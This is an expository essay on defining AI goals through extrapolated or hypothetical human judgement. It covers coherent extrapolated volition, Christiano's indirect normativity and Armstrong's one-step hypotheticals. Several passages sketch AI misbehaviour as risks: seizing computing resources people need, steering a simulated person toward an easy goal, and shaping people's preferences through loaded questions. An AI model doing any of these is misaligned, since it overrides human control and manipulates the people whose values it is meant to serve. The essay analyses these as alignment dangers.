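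These defences support using a strange case to show that someone doesn't really hold a principle, or to reject a candidate value function such as *V′*. They don't support collecting verdicts on strange worlds and having an AI system carry them out, which would come close to the abuse that Stoner and Swartwood describe. Philosophers also pick cases that are simple enough to judge, whereas an optimiser picks worlds for their high scores, whether or not people can judge them.

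In *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?*, Elster (2011) rejects the argument that moral principles exist to guide action in this world, so outlandish cases are irrelevant. He finds a different objection more plausible, that people can't apply their moral competence to a case they have failed to imagine properly. On his account, the competence itself isn't limited to this world.

Elster's diagnosis is more hopeful than Armstrong's or Alexander's. If the problem is weak imagination, people who hesitate over the copied minds could reach a verdict with a fuller picture, perhaps after long conversations with the copies. But if the concept of survival no longer clearly applies, they could know the copies as well as they know their own families and still disagree about who had died. One test is whether judgements converge as people learn more about a case. Convergence would favour Elster, unless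 the way the questioner presented the details produced it. The willing slaves seem to fit Armstrong's account better, since the story already makes their contentment very vivid and readers still don't know whether to change them.

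## Defining values by what people would want under ideal conditions

One strategy for giving an AI system its goals is to describe conditions in which people would work out what they value, and have the system act on whatever they would conclude, instead of listing their values directly. The hope is that enough thought might let people answer questions they can't answer today, such as whether an imperfect copy of a mind is the same person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Indirect normativity* defines it as any attempt to specify an AI system's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

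Yudkowsky explains why a list of values is dangerous. For illustration, he treats human values as a sum of 245 components and supposes that programmers copy only ten. A system that optimised those ten would ignore the other 235, and might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted features supports the same conclusion. Defining values by reference to human judgement includes things that nobody remembered to write down. It also leaves room for moral change. Future people may condemn some ordinary practice of today as people now condemn slavery, and a fixed list could preserve that practice forever.

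### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, though in an obvious sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this want Fred's volition. Working it out takes one small correction to Fred's beliefs.

Suppose Fred comes from an island where nobody has heard of computers, and someone asks what he would want the code of a powerful AI system to look like. To answer, he would need years of education and would have to resolve moral questions he has never considered. The program he wrote would probably depend on how those years went, and the present Fred might not recognise any of the people he could become. But some of his present wishes already apply to the system. For example, he wouldn't want anyone to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he may not know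 what a paperclip is.

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust such an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much the result contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not offered one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would accept the correction about the boxes at once, so the distance is short. If the distance were long, he would find his own volition incomprehensible.

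Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this to the whole of humanity. It is what people would wish for after four changes:

| Change | What it does | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| They know more | Corrects mistakes of fact | Fred asks for box B |
| They think faster | Adds time and ability to think | Someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana finds a simple one |
| They are more the people they wish they were | Weakens desires they reject in themselves | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing |
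| They have grown up further together | Includes the influence people have on one another | Fred's volition isn't what he would decide alone in a padded cell |

The AI system then acts only where the results are predictable and people's wishes support one another. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also wants the system to need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow, that would be a fairly good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake.

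People's wishes also govern the procedure itself, including which of their desires it should count. Yudkowsky sees CEV as a starting point whose main purpose is to find out what people would want in its place. It might replace itself with a different procedure, or shut down if people wouldn't want their extrapolated wishes carried out. This is why he starts from humanity as a whole instead of giving each person a separate volition. A collective procedure could hand everything over to individuals, but separate individual procedures couldn't revise the rules for how they interact.

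Yudkowsky accepts that this openness carries the risk that 80 per cent of humanity might turn out to be selfish on reflection and vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He still won't write a bill of rights into the starting procedure, because he thinks the programmers would then be ruling everyone else, and he expects he would get at least three of any ten rights wrong. Instead, he considers a safeguard, a Last Judge who would approve or reject the predicted outcome. But the judge's horror might be poor evidence that the outcome is bad. Yudkowsky points out that most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage if someone had shown them the year 2000.

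People's extrapolated wishes may also fail to cohere. In that case, the correct output is that humanity wants nothing in this sense, and the system should stop instead of forcing an answer. Yudkowsky would let the programmers try a few other reasonable definitions of "want", perhaps three, but warns that trying sixteen to find one they like would defeat the purpose.

### Christiano's mathematical version

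Yudkowsky describes his own definition as poetic, and a computer needs something more exact. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to supply it. His construction goes roughly as follows:

1. Specify a mathematical model of one human brain.
2. Specify an imaginary environment in which the modelled person has vast computing resources and as much time as they need, perhaps centuries.
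3. Let the person reflect there on what is good, using those resources to help.
4. Define the AI system's utility function, *U*, as whatever the person finally decides on.

The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this with defining *n* as the number of primes below 2^(2^100). The definition is exact, and a mathematician can estimate *n* although nobody can carry out the count. Similarly, the AI system would only need beliefs about what the simulation would produce and wouldn't have to run it. A system with modest hardware could therefore have this goal from the start and improve its estimate as it became more capable.

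The construction also lets people build an AI system under time pressure without first settling what is good, because they pass that question to someone who has no deadline. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano likewise takes the utility of a world to be how good he would judge it after idealised reflection.

Christiano believed his formalisation was the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that a system could pursue it without restrictions and not obviously cause a catastrophe. He didn't offer it as an adequate solution to controlling AI. It may not meet even the "not terrible" standard, because if working out *U* takes enormous amounts of computation, a system trying to work it out has a reason to take over whatever it could use for computing, including things people need.

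The simulated person knows that their answer will become the goal of a powerful AI system, and they may try to predict how the system would behave under various answers. Its behaviour would then affect their decision, and a system that understood this might behave in whatever way led them to choose an easy goal to achieve. The simulated person could avoid this problem by not modelling the system until they knew how to do so safely, but they would have to notice the danger first.

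### Ideal advisers in philosophy

Philosophers discussed ideal judges long before anyone proposed building one into a machine. Richard Brandt held that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to all the relevant facts. Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of that person would want the actual person to want. This can differ from what the informed version would want for itself, because the two have different needs. For example, a fully informed person has no use for a dictionary but may want their less informed self to buy one. David Lewis defined value in terms of what people would want themselves to desire once they had imagined it as fully as they could.

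These theories explain how people can be wrong about their own good even if no values exist independently of people. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink what he thinks is gin, but the glass contains petrol. He has no reason to drink it, because he wouldn't want to if he knew what it was. The theories also seem to describe how people deliberate when they ask what they would think if they were calmer or understood the situation better.

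Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, brought this tradition to AI. They argue that human values are complex and hard to specify, and recommend theories of ideal preference as a promising basis for machine ethics. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, considers CEV a possible first-best solution, but thinks it may be so hard to implement that less ideal approaches are also worth exploring.

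A philosopher who uses this theory to explain what a person's good consists in needs there to be an answer about what the ideal version of that person would want, even if nobody can discover it. An AI developer also needs the system to estimate that answer well. Objections to the philosophical theory therefore also count against the engineering proposal, which has further problems.

### One person, many ideal versions

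The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati argue that full information may not produce a single point of view. To compare two lives properly, the ideal judge has to know what each is like to live. But part of what a sheltered life is like may depend on never having known anything else, and a judge who has lived many other lives can't experience it that way. People also react differently to the same experience depending on their character, so someone has to decide which character the judge should have while experiencing these lives.

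The order of experiences can matter even if the judge has all of them. Suppose a woman gives life satisfaction and positive emotion equal weight in her idea of happiness. To inform herself, she spends ten years building a company and ten years playing in a dance band. The company moves her halfway from her current view towards counting only satisfaction, and the band moves her halfway towards counting only emotion. If she starts with the band, her weight on satisfaction falls from 50 to 25 per cent and then rises to 62.5. If she starts with the company, it rises to 75 and then falls to 37.5. She would end up saying that Finland, with its high satisfaction, is happier than Costa Rica if she started with the band, and the opposite if she started with the company.

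Longer reflection would bring the two together, as a defender might reply, only if people change their minds in certain ways. In this example, if she alternates between the band and the company forever, her weight on satisfaction ends up swinging between one third and two thirds, depending on which she did last. If she instead gives equal weight to her starting view and to what each decade taught her, she arrives at 50 per cent in either order. Nobody has evidence about how people change their minds over periods as long as these proposals require.

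Yudkowsky gives some reasons to expect people to converge. Many quarrels rest on factual disagreements that more knowledge would resolve. Hatreds also tend to cancel out because each side hates the other, while the wishes of people who care about everyone add up. These reasons seem stronger for disputes that rest on mistakes than for disputes about population ethics, where well-informed people who wish each other well still disagree. Yudkowsky allows that different reasonable starting definitions might settle into different final ones, which he accepts as long as each leads to a good place to live.

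Partial agreement may be enough for many purposes. The two versions of the woman disagree about Finland, but neither would prefer a country with low satisfaction and low emotion. If almost every reasonable way of idealising a person produces a version who rejects a plan, that is a strong reason against the plan, even if the versions can't agree on what to do instead.

Some people argue that deferring to reflection is a safe bet: if it converges, people gain, and if it doesn't, all the results are equally good, so nothing is lost. This is a good argument for someone with no firm views. But a person who already cares deeply about something, and would still care after checking for obvious mistakes, might lose that value because her reflection went one of several arbitrary ways.

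### Choosing among the ideal versions

A vote among the ideal versions may not produce a winner. Suppose three versions are choosing between three careers. One ranks medicine first, then music, then law. Another ranks music first, then law, then medicine, and the last ranks law first, then medicine, then music. Two of the three prefer medicine to music, two prefer music to law, and two prefer law to medicine, so no career beats both of the others. Giving two points for each first place and one for each second place also produces a tie, with three points for each career.

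With many more voters, exact ties would be rare, and extreme options might lose because their few supporters would face broad opposition. Some voting rule could probably produce an answer nearly every time, but different rules can produce different winners, so someone must choose the rule. The result may also mean little to the person it concerns. If she learned that medicine had won a vote among many imagined versions of herself, who supported it for incompatible reasons, she might reasonably feel no inclination to become a doctor.

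Another solution is to let the actual person choose. Suppose she could look over all her ideal versions, each informed and consistent, with a complete view of how to live. None has more authority than the others, so she picks the one she would most like to become, and she ought to do whatever that version would want her to do. She doesn't have to pick the one most like her present self, since she might find something in a stranger version that she had been looking for all her life.

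The person's ignorance was the reason for idealising, but it does less damage when she makes the final choice, because every option has already passed a test for factual mistakes and inconsistency. She is now choosing what sort of person to be, and she has at least as good a claim to make that choice as anybody else. People already make similar choices when they pick a role model or turn down a job because of the sort of person it would make them.

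This is an attractive account of how someone might decide about her own life, but it is much less helpful to the designer of an AI system. Nobody can look over all their ideal versions, so the system would have to estimate which one a person would pick if she could, and that is another extreme hypothetical. Her pick might depend on the order in which she met the candidates or on how well each one spoke. The system would also need a way to combine the choices of billions of people. The proposal does suggest a useful limit, which is that if several options survive every correction people accept, the choice among them belongs to those people.

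### Values hidden in the procedure

Someone has to decide which changes to a person count as improvements. If Fred wants a diamond and is wrong about which box holds it, correcting his belief is uncontroversial, because it only helps him get what he already wants. But most theorists also want the ideal judge to be calm, impartial and able to imagine other people's lives vividly, and it is harder to say why a person's calm judgments should count for more than their angry ones. In astronomy, calm observers are more reliable because they make fewer errors about the stars. If values don't exist apart from people's attitudes, there is no independent fact about them for a calm person to judge more accurately.

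Fred's wish to kill Steve raises the same difficulty. Yudkowsky leaves the wish out of Fred's volition because Fred rejects hatred as a reason for killing and would be horrified later. Fred has both the hatred and the wish to be free of it, and letting the second override the first is a value judgement, even though almost everyone will approve of the result. If someone had been raised to be ashamed of a harmless desire, the same rule would remove the desire and keep the shame.

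A mathematical definition still requires such judgements. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* lists the decisions that Christiano's construction requires, such as whose brain to model, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long. Whoever writes the model also has to decide whether to include hunger. Hungry people think less clearly and are less charitable, which is a reason to leave it out, but knowing what hunger is like may be part of why people care about the hungry. Over centuries of simulated thought, a small difference at the start could lead to very different conclusions.

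The obvious remedy is to idealise each person in the way they would choose. But people are unsure how they ought to reflect, just as they are unsure what to value, and they can choose badly. Someone might prefer a procedure that fixes their religious or political beliefs at the outset and never exposes those beliefs to doubt. If their present preference is final, we cannot call this choice a mistake.

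If a person's ideal self chooses how to idealise him instead, the definition becomes circular, because one must know how to idealise him before one can ask. Checking whether the ideal self approves of the procedure that produced it is far too weak a test, because someone brainwashed by a cult will usually say the process helped him see the truth.

A more promising reply is to start with a small improvement that nearly everyone trusts and let the improved person choose the next one. People might first imagine themselves rested and safe from war, then ask what those people would change, and so on. Yudkowsky makes a related point about wisdom. Nobody can define wisdom as whatever they would call wisdom if they were wiser. A person has to start from her current understanding and ask how she would define wisdom if she knew a little more, then how that slightly wiser person would define it.

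This removes the circle, since each step uses only a judgement that is already available, but values could still drift. Suppose each step has a 99 per cent chance of preserving what the original person cared about, and later steps never repair earlier damage. After a hundred steps, the chance that everything has survived is about 37 per cent. Later steps might repair some of the damage, but the people taking them might not recognise it as damage. The method is most convincing at the beginning, when the improvements are things like removing the danger of extinction or giving people time to talk. After a few steps the easy improvements run out, and people again face hard questions about which kinds of reflection are best.

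### When the ideal judge is a stranger

Taken literally, "full information" requires a mind that can hold every relevant fact, which no human brain could do. Such a mind would have concepts that the original person lacks. It might want to fill the world with something it could explain to that person only by a loose comparison to music, and insist that choosing anything else would be a terrible mistake. The person would have no way to tell whether it had discovered something wonderful or had become a different creature with different tastes. We don't decide how to treat a goldfish by asking what it would want if it understood physics, so a defender of full information needs to explain why humans are different.

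Becoming an ideal judge may also corrupt a person's values, since some books or experiences may change people's values without giving them a good reason. Suppose everyone who takes a certain drug comes to believe that its effects are the highest good. They may have learned how good the experience is, or the drug may simply have made them want more. One possible test for corruption is whether the same method could have persuaded them of anything, as a skilful hypnotist might. But this test would also count against people's attachment to their home town, since they grow attached to whatever town they were born in, and few would call that brainwashing.

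Centuries in a simulation could also subtly weaken a person's commitment to helping others. Many people develop this commitment because they meet suffering that somebody must do something about now. A person in an ideal environment has no sick neighbours and no deadline, so she might come to think about morality carefully but without urgency. This would probably change her judgement, though it is hard to say whether for better or worse.

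Yudkowsky takes seriously the danger that extrapolated selves may be strange to us. He thinks that in ordinary life nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and are too eager to interfere for others' good. He allows an AI system to go further, but gives distant selves more power to forbid than to command. A strange self that can only veto will do less harm than one that can rearrange the world, though a veto can still do harm if it blocks a vaccine or an escape from a disaster. Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals avoid most of the distance between the actual and extrapolated person by changing only the question and leaving the person as they are.

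### Estimating a judgement nobody will make

Even with a perfect definition of *U*, the system would have only an estimate of it, *U′*, because the centuries of reflection never happen. *U* itself may also be a poor substitute for what the simulated person was looking for, because they might settle on a view that seems better than similar views but isn't the best overall. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses Goodhart's law to argue that optimising the function the person settled on would look very different from optimising the right one, even if their function was a reasonable approximation.

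A proxy can therefore diverge from human values because the defined procedure fails to capture what people value, or because the system is wrong about what the procedure would produce. Goodhart's Curse and the theorems about catastrophic proxies apply in both cases.

A defender can answer that *U′* differs from an ordinary proxy because the system treats it as only an estimate. A system trained to maximise thumbs-up clicks has no reason to check what the clicks reflect, but one that aims to satisfy *U* has a reason to look for its own mistakes. It could observe people or ask them questions to learn how they reason. This is why Yudkowsky wants the definition to turn the problem into a question of fact. He also doesn't think the system needs a complete answer. It might conclude with 99 per cent confidence that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree with some proposal on reflection,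 which could be enough for what he calls "emergency first aid".

This reply improves on a fixed proxy, but it relies on the system accurately measuring how unreliable its estimates are. In the experiments with gold reward models, researchers could see the true score fall while the proxy rose, but nobody will ever see how a person's views develop over a thousand years of simulated thought. People can check predictions about a week or a year of reflection. The system must then extrapolate from these to much longer periods, and proxies tend to fail at such unfamiliar extremes.

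How much errors in the estimate matter depends on how the system uses it. Christiano's formal goal is something to maximise, so the search tends to favour options that *U′* overrates. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want CEV to look for a solution that is good enough across the whole spread of predicted wishes, and to leave them to decide the rest themselves. Suppose one plan is fairly good on all of a hundred plausible predictions, and another is superb on sixty and dreadful on forty. A system that maximises the average may well choose the second. One that acts only on broad agreement will choose the first and be less exposed to an error in any single prediction, though it still has to predict correctly which plans have broad agreement.

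### An adviser who can be overruled

Many of these difficulties come from treating the ideal judge as what makes something valuable. They are much less serious if the judge is only a source of advice. A tired manager about to send an angry email can ask what she would think in the morning. She doesn't need to know which possible morning is authoritative, or whether a better rested self would disagree. Asking the question draws her attention to something she may be neglecting, and she can ignore the answer if it seems mad.

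People can consult several imagined advisers in this way and trust some more than others. It makes sense to trust a version of oneself who understands the facts and has merely had more time to think over one whose reasons are incomprehensible. If all the advisers object to a plan, it is probably flawed. If they disagree, the person has to choose, and that choice may partly settle what the person's values are. Someone who learned that a seemingly ideal process would turn them into a tyrant could conclude that the process was bad, rather than accept tyranny as their true value.

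Yudkowsky says that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) has no moral authority and that he would be under no obligation to change his opinions to match its results. A person can reject an imagined adviser's advice in this way because she has her own views to judge it by. An AI system whose only goal is to carry out the predicted verdict has no such views, so people can correct it only if its designers have given them a way to refuse the verdict.

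## Asking short questions about unfamiliar cases

An AI system could try to learn what people value by finding out, or estimating, how an actual person would react to a short question about a case they have never considered. It would not have to predict what an ideal judge would conclude. Armstrong calls such questions one-step hypotheticals. His example in *One-step hypothetical preferences* is whether Neanderthals should have human rights if a tribe of them turned up today.

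A one-step hypothetical asks people, as they are now, about an unfamiliar case. It differs from an everyday question such as "Should your neighbours have human rights?", which most people can answer readily. It also differs from an extreme hypothetical such as "What rights would you give the Neanderthals if you knew everything and had a thousand years to think?", which asks about a vastly improved self whose answer nobody can observe. Armstrong describes the one-step hypothetical as the first tentative step of coherent extrapolated volition. He expects the answers to contradict each other more often than answers to everyday questions do, but he doesn't expect them to be random.

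### Judgements inside a mental model

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong describes a proof that nobody can infer both an agent's preferences and its rationality from behaviour alone. For example, a man who loses at chess every week may be a weak player who wants to win or a strong player who wants to lose. Armstrong therefore assumes that preferences lie in people's mental models, the small pictures of the world in which they judge one thing better than another. A lie about what one wants doesn't count as evidence of a preference, because the liar's words differ from what they are picturing.

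Suppose a woman is gossiping about four friends. For each pair, her model might have one variable for whether they are lovers and two more for what each of the other friends believes about it (that they are, that they aren't, or neither). That makes 6 variables with two values and 12 with three, which allow about 34 million combinations. She never thinks about most of them. She may simply judge that it is worse if one friend believes something false about two others.

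This judgement compares two sets of states, *S* and *S′*, that differ in a few variables and leave the rest open. Armstrong represents it by a function *J* with the property

*J*(*S*, *S′*) = −*J*(*S′*, *S*)

*J* is positive if she prefers *S*, and its size is the strength of her preference. It is a partial function because it has a value only for pairs she has compared.

One commenter doubted the equation because a person may prefer an apple to an orange today and the orange tomorrow. Armstrong answered that such preferences depend on circumstances, so the two days involve different states. The commenter accepted this but worried that if people overlook such a simple condition, they may overlook others that matter more.

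### Why the questions are short

At any moment a person has only one or two of these models in mind. While Armstrong is trying to explain an idea, he isn't thinking about his taste in music, though he could describe it at once if asked. A short intervention, such as a friend's question, an email or something on television, brings a different model to mind, and the person only has to think, not reply.

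Armstrong allows the question to come at any time within a period of perhaps a week, because some moments are bad for reflection. A much longer period would give the person's values time to change. He also requires it to be the first question in that period. If there are a thousand possible questions, the procedure uses a thousand versions of the same week, with one question in each, so an answer about Neanderthals can't depend on an earlier question about apes.

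These limits are meant to help the questioner record a person's values without changing them. They matter most when the questioner is an AI system whose success will depend on satisfying the values it records, because it could gain by leading people to want things that are easy to provide. A single brief question gives it little opportunity to do this, although it could still use loaded wording.

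Short questions also tend to produce single judgements. *Simple and composite partial preferences* uses the example of a relic threatened by the fire at Notre-Dame Cathedral, which ten firefighters could save with a 10 per cent chance that all of them would die. One person might immediately think that no object is worth a life. Another might reason that the expected loss is one life, that millions of people would value the relic, that firefighters accept such risks, and that they are probably young. The post treats this second answer as several preferences joined by reasoning, and counts only the separate preferences as basic data.

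The long answer still looks like a better guide to what the firefighters should do. If the procedure records only the parts of that answer, it needs a good way to recombine them.

### The price of a violin

In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) imagines trying to find out how much someone would pay for a small violin. Hypothetical questions asked at different times and in different words produce prices that average about 5.5, but the prices vary with the time of day and with whether the question truthfully mentions that the violin is handmade.

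Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose there are eight morning answers with an average of 4, eight midday answers with an average of 6, and four evening answers with an average of 7.5. At each time of day, half the questions include the word "handmade", which adds 2 to the price. There are several reasonable ways to summarise these answers:

| Method | Price |
|---|---|
| Average all twenty answers | 5.5 |
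| Give each time of day equal weight | 5.8 |
| Give each time of day equal weight and leave out "handmade" questions | 4.8 |
| Use only evening answers | 7.5 |
| Use only morning answers and leave out "handmade" questions | 3.0 |

More answers would make each of these figures more precise but wouldn't show which one to use. Armstrong would look at the person's meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences. They may think their evening self represents them best, or that their liking for handmade things is a passing reaction to a word. If they have no view, the procedure's designer has to choose a default.

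Armstrong thinks that in practice a questioner would get one or two answers before the questions changed the person's attitude to the violin. But the questioner could learn the person's habits from other purchases. Suppose the person answers only once, offering 8.5 in the evening in response to a question containing the word "handmade". If their evening offers are usually 1.7 above their daily average, and "handmade" usually adds another 1, the estimate for the violin is 8.5 − 1.7 − 1 = 5.8. This assumes that the person's habits are the same for violins as for other purchases.

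### Combining answers that conflict

Version 0.9 of Armstrong's research agenda (2019) describes how to turn one person's answers into a utility function, a form that human preferences don't naturally take. Armstrong wants a utility function for its stability. Without one, people's choices can depend on the order in which they see the options, and their preferences may drift in directions nobody chose.

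The procedure groups similar answers and extends them beyond the original question. For example, a fear of being mugged in one alley becomes a general dislike of violence and theft. *Full toy model for preference learning* gives each comparison an average strength, *w*, across many wordings. It then uses a formula that, for simple comparisons, chooses the utilities *U* that make this sum as small as possible:

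Σ *w* × (*U*(better) − *U*(worse) − *w*)²

Suppose a councillor is deciding what to build on an empty plot. She prefers a library to a park with strength 3, and a park to a car park with strength 3. But when asked to compare the car park with the library, she remembers her trouble parking that morning and prefers the car park with strength 1. Without this last answer, the library would score 6 points more than the car park. With it, the library scores 1.6 more than the park, and the park 1.6 more than the car park, so the library's lead over the car park falls to 3.2. The order stays the same, but one weak contrary answer almost halves the gap. If all three answers had strength 1, they would cancel out and the three options would score the same.

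Meta-preferences can change the strengths before this calculation. If the councillor firmly wanted that morning's parking not to influence her, her last answer would lose its weight and the difference would return to 6. Armstrong treats preferences about oneself, such as wanting to be honest, as more fragile than preferences about the world. He therefore combines preferences about oneself by a method close to taking the lowest score, so that a large gain on one can't easily make up for a loss on another.

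The toy model, in which a robot sorts blue eggs and red cubes on a conveyor belt, also shows a weakness. The robot dislikes each step that an egg takes along the belt, but it has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg elsewhere. Without that comparison, the formula gives the two groups the same average utility. An egg near the start of the belt therefore gets a positive value, although nothing in the robot's preferences supports this. Most comparisons will be missing for a real person too, so default rules like this one could determine much of the result.

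### Remote cases

Armstrong gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, even if the person feels certain, because a word's usual connotations may no longer fit together there. Sometimes the connotations can replace the word. Someone who prefers "natural" products may mean healthy, traditional and non-polluting ones, and these ideas remain usable in more situations than "natural" does. Armstrong later told AXRP that physicists extended the concept of energy in a similar way when relativity replaced older theories.

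Another difficulty is deciding whether to use a person's present opinion about a remote situation or the opinion they would have in it. Armstrong imagines a rich man who says that if he were poor, he would save before he spent, but who would actually spend first. The man might also say that he would ask his personal accountant for advice. The procedure can ignore this answer because it rests on a mistake about what being poor is like.

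Neither of the other two opinions is clearly the right one to use. The first is the man's real opinion now, but if he became poor, it would bind him to a view he no longer held. He doesn't hold the second and may never hold it. The second would also depend on whether medical bills, alcoholism or a bad investment had made him poor, so an AI system could influence the answer by choosing how he became poor. Armstrong doesn't choose between the two opinions. He requires the final result to be acceptable whichever one the procedure uses, and takes unresolved ambiguity as a reason to avoid the situation. This is a useful check, but it doesn't settle what to do if the two opinions lead to very different results and the situation is unavoidable.

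### Comparison with reflective equilibrium

Judgements about cases also conflict with general principles in reflective equilibrium, the method behind Stoner and Swartwood's defence of strange examples. John Rawls named the method and Norman Daniels developed it. A person using it revises judgements or principles until they agree. Suppose a woman believes that only members of her own species have rights, but judges that Neanderthals have them too. She could extend her principle to all creatures that can reason, or decide that her judgement was a mistake.

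The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes narrow and wide versions of reflective equilibrium. In the narrow version, a person fits principles to her initial judgements with only minor changes. In the wide version, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant theories from other fields, and she may revise anything.

Rawls and Armstrong both start from judgements about cases, but they treat doubtful ones differently. Rawls leaves out judgements that people make hesitantly, or when they are upset or stand to gain. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Reflective Equilibrium* also excludes judgements that change over time. Armstrong keeps unstable answers because the way they vary with wording and timing is evidence. Philosophers who object to Rawls's filter give him some support. For example, someone with far-right views might feel a faint,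 hesitant attraction to equality, and the filter would remove that judgement even though it is the one most likely to improve their views.

The methods also differ in how much they let a person's values change. Armstrong points out that someone with no preferences, or very simple ones, can reach equilibrium easily, and that a person's values could change a lot before that person endorsed them. He imagines a version of himself who keeps widening his compassion until he values insects as much as humans, then rocks as much as humans, and finally removes humans to protect mountains. Armstrong wants the resulting values to be consistent and close to the person's original ones, so his approach is more like the narrow version.

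Staying close to a person's starting values is a disadvantage if those values are bad. Armstrong accepts that his procedure would give a cruel person a cruel utility function, except for any cruelty that rested on factual mistakes or that the person wished to lose. Wide reflective equilibrium allows a complete moral conversion but doesn't guarantee one, since someone firmly committed to random killing might remain committed after considering every argument.

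In reflective equilibrium, people make the revisions themselves, whereas in Armstrong's procedure an algorithm makes them. Armstrong expects people to reject almost any utility function the algorithm assigns to them, just because a machine produced it. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that language models could instead assist with wide reflective equilibrium by comparing principles, inventing counterexamples and pointing out inconsistent judgements. People would still make the decisions, though Neuman warns that a model may write a polished compromise that hides a real disagreement.

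### Whether a question creates its answer

The commenter Avturchin worried that someone might answer the Neanderthal question at random and then stick to the answer to seem consistent. Armstrong replied that the later behaviour is irrelevant, because nobody would ask the person all these questions. He also conceded that the hypotheticals would partly reveal hidden preferences and partly force choices that could have gone another way.

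His reply leaves open whether answering the question creates a preference. Comparing answers across many wordings partly tests this. If a woman supports rights for the Neanderthals in 95 of 100 versions of her week, she probably had some settled tendency beforehand. If she does so in 52, the wording or her mood probably decided her answer. But agreement isn't proof, because a phrase that appears in every version, such as "human rights", could push all the answers the same way.

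Answers vary even in more familiar cases. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should receive a kidney. The larger of their two studies recruited 82 people and repeated six pairs of patients twice in each session, shuffling the order of the patients and facts to disguise the repeats. People gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time on the three uncontroversial pairs and 86 to 88 per cent of the time on the three controversial ones. They took back a choice before confirming it in fewer than 2 per cent of cases, so wrong clicks probably explain little of the variation. Answers were less stable when people found the choice difficult.

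A person who gives their usual answer 86 per cent of the time will contradict themselves about 24 per cent of the time when asked twice, if the two answers are independent. The majority of three such answers will match the usual one about 95 per cent of the time. Repetition therefore reduces random variation, but it can't show whether the usual answer reflects a value or a stable bias. Actually repeating a question also breaks Armstrong's rule that only the first question counts, and disguising the repeats only partly solves this.

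Choosing each question based on the answers so far also breaks the rule. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) points out that such methods commonly assume stable preferences. If an early answer was a whim, the questioner could end up asking the remaining questions about the wrong distinctions.

Expertise doesn't seem to remove these effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order and framing of cases influenced professional philosophers. Neither reflection nor familiarity with the topic reduced this influence. Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that people can learn about such biases and correct for them. Armstrong's procedure averages over wordings instead, but somebody still has to decide which wordings are fair enough to include.

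### Whether later answers are better

Armstrong regards answers after the first one or two as tainted. A commenter, tailcalled, asked whether the early answers might be the bad ones, since people's opinions usually improve when they think longer.

Whether a person's earlier or later answer is better evidence of what she values depends on what changed her mind. If a buyer lowers her offer for a violin because she has noticed a crack in it, the later price is better evidence. If she raises it because the seller praised her taste, the earlier price is better. Moral questions are harder because people may disagree about whether an argument taught her something or merely persuaded her. Her first answers are good evidence of what she thought at first, but they aren't necessarily the best evidence of what she values.

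Armstrong can give some weight to a person's later thought through her meta-preferences, such as a wish to be less biased. But he is wary of a general wish to believe any long theory that sounds convincing, because many incompatible theories could convince the same person. This caution protects her from a manipulative questioner, but it also limits what she can learn from a good teacher. Researchers who experiment with guided dialogue accept more influence from the questioner in return for more considered answers.

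### Estimating answers to questions nobody asks

Armstrong acknowledges that nobody could ask a person the vast number of possible questions, let alone ask each one in a separate version of the same week. An AI system would have to estimate the answers, so its model of the person's values would still be a proxy.

He argues that moderate errors should change the outcome without making it much worse. Suppose someone gives about equal weight to total and average welfare. A powerful AI system that used weights of 45 and 55 per cent might create a very different future from one that used equal weights, but few people have values so exact that they would find one future acceptable and the other disastrous. He also argues that a capable system could recognise any outcome that people would clearly recognise as terrible, such as ending all human contact because relationships sometimes cause pain.

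This is plausible for outcomes on which people have clear verdicts. It is less reassuring about morally underdefined situations, where people have no clear verdicts. The estimate could also contain one of Cross and colleagues' thin spikes. The ability to recognise terrible outcomes would protect people from such a spike only if that ability also controlled what the system did.

*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* suggests that much of the difficulty may lie hidden in the first stage, because the system cannot interpret an answer without knowing which mental model the person was using. It also argues against relying on people's views about how to combine their preferences, since following those views would often be disastrous. A commenter on the toy model adds that people may use rating scales inconsistently without realising it, so a system should learn from more than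 their answers. Armstrong gave the approach about a 10 per cent chance of leading to safe AI, and a 95 per cent chance of producing ideas useful to other methods.

One-step hypotheticals have a practical advantage over predictions of ideal judgement because people can check some of the estimates. For example, a system can predict how a woman will answer the Neanderthal question, and then somebody can ask her. But such checks would cover only a small sample of questions, and a system that optimises strongly may depend on answers far outside that sample.

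## Reflective dialogue as a way to build a reward model

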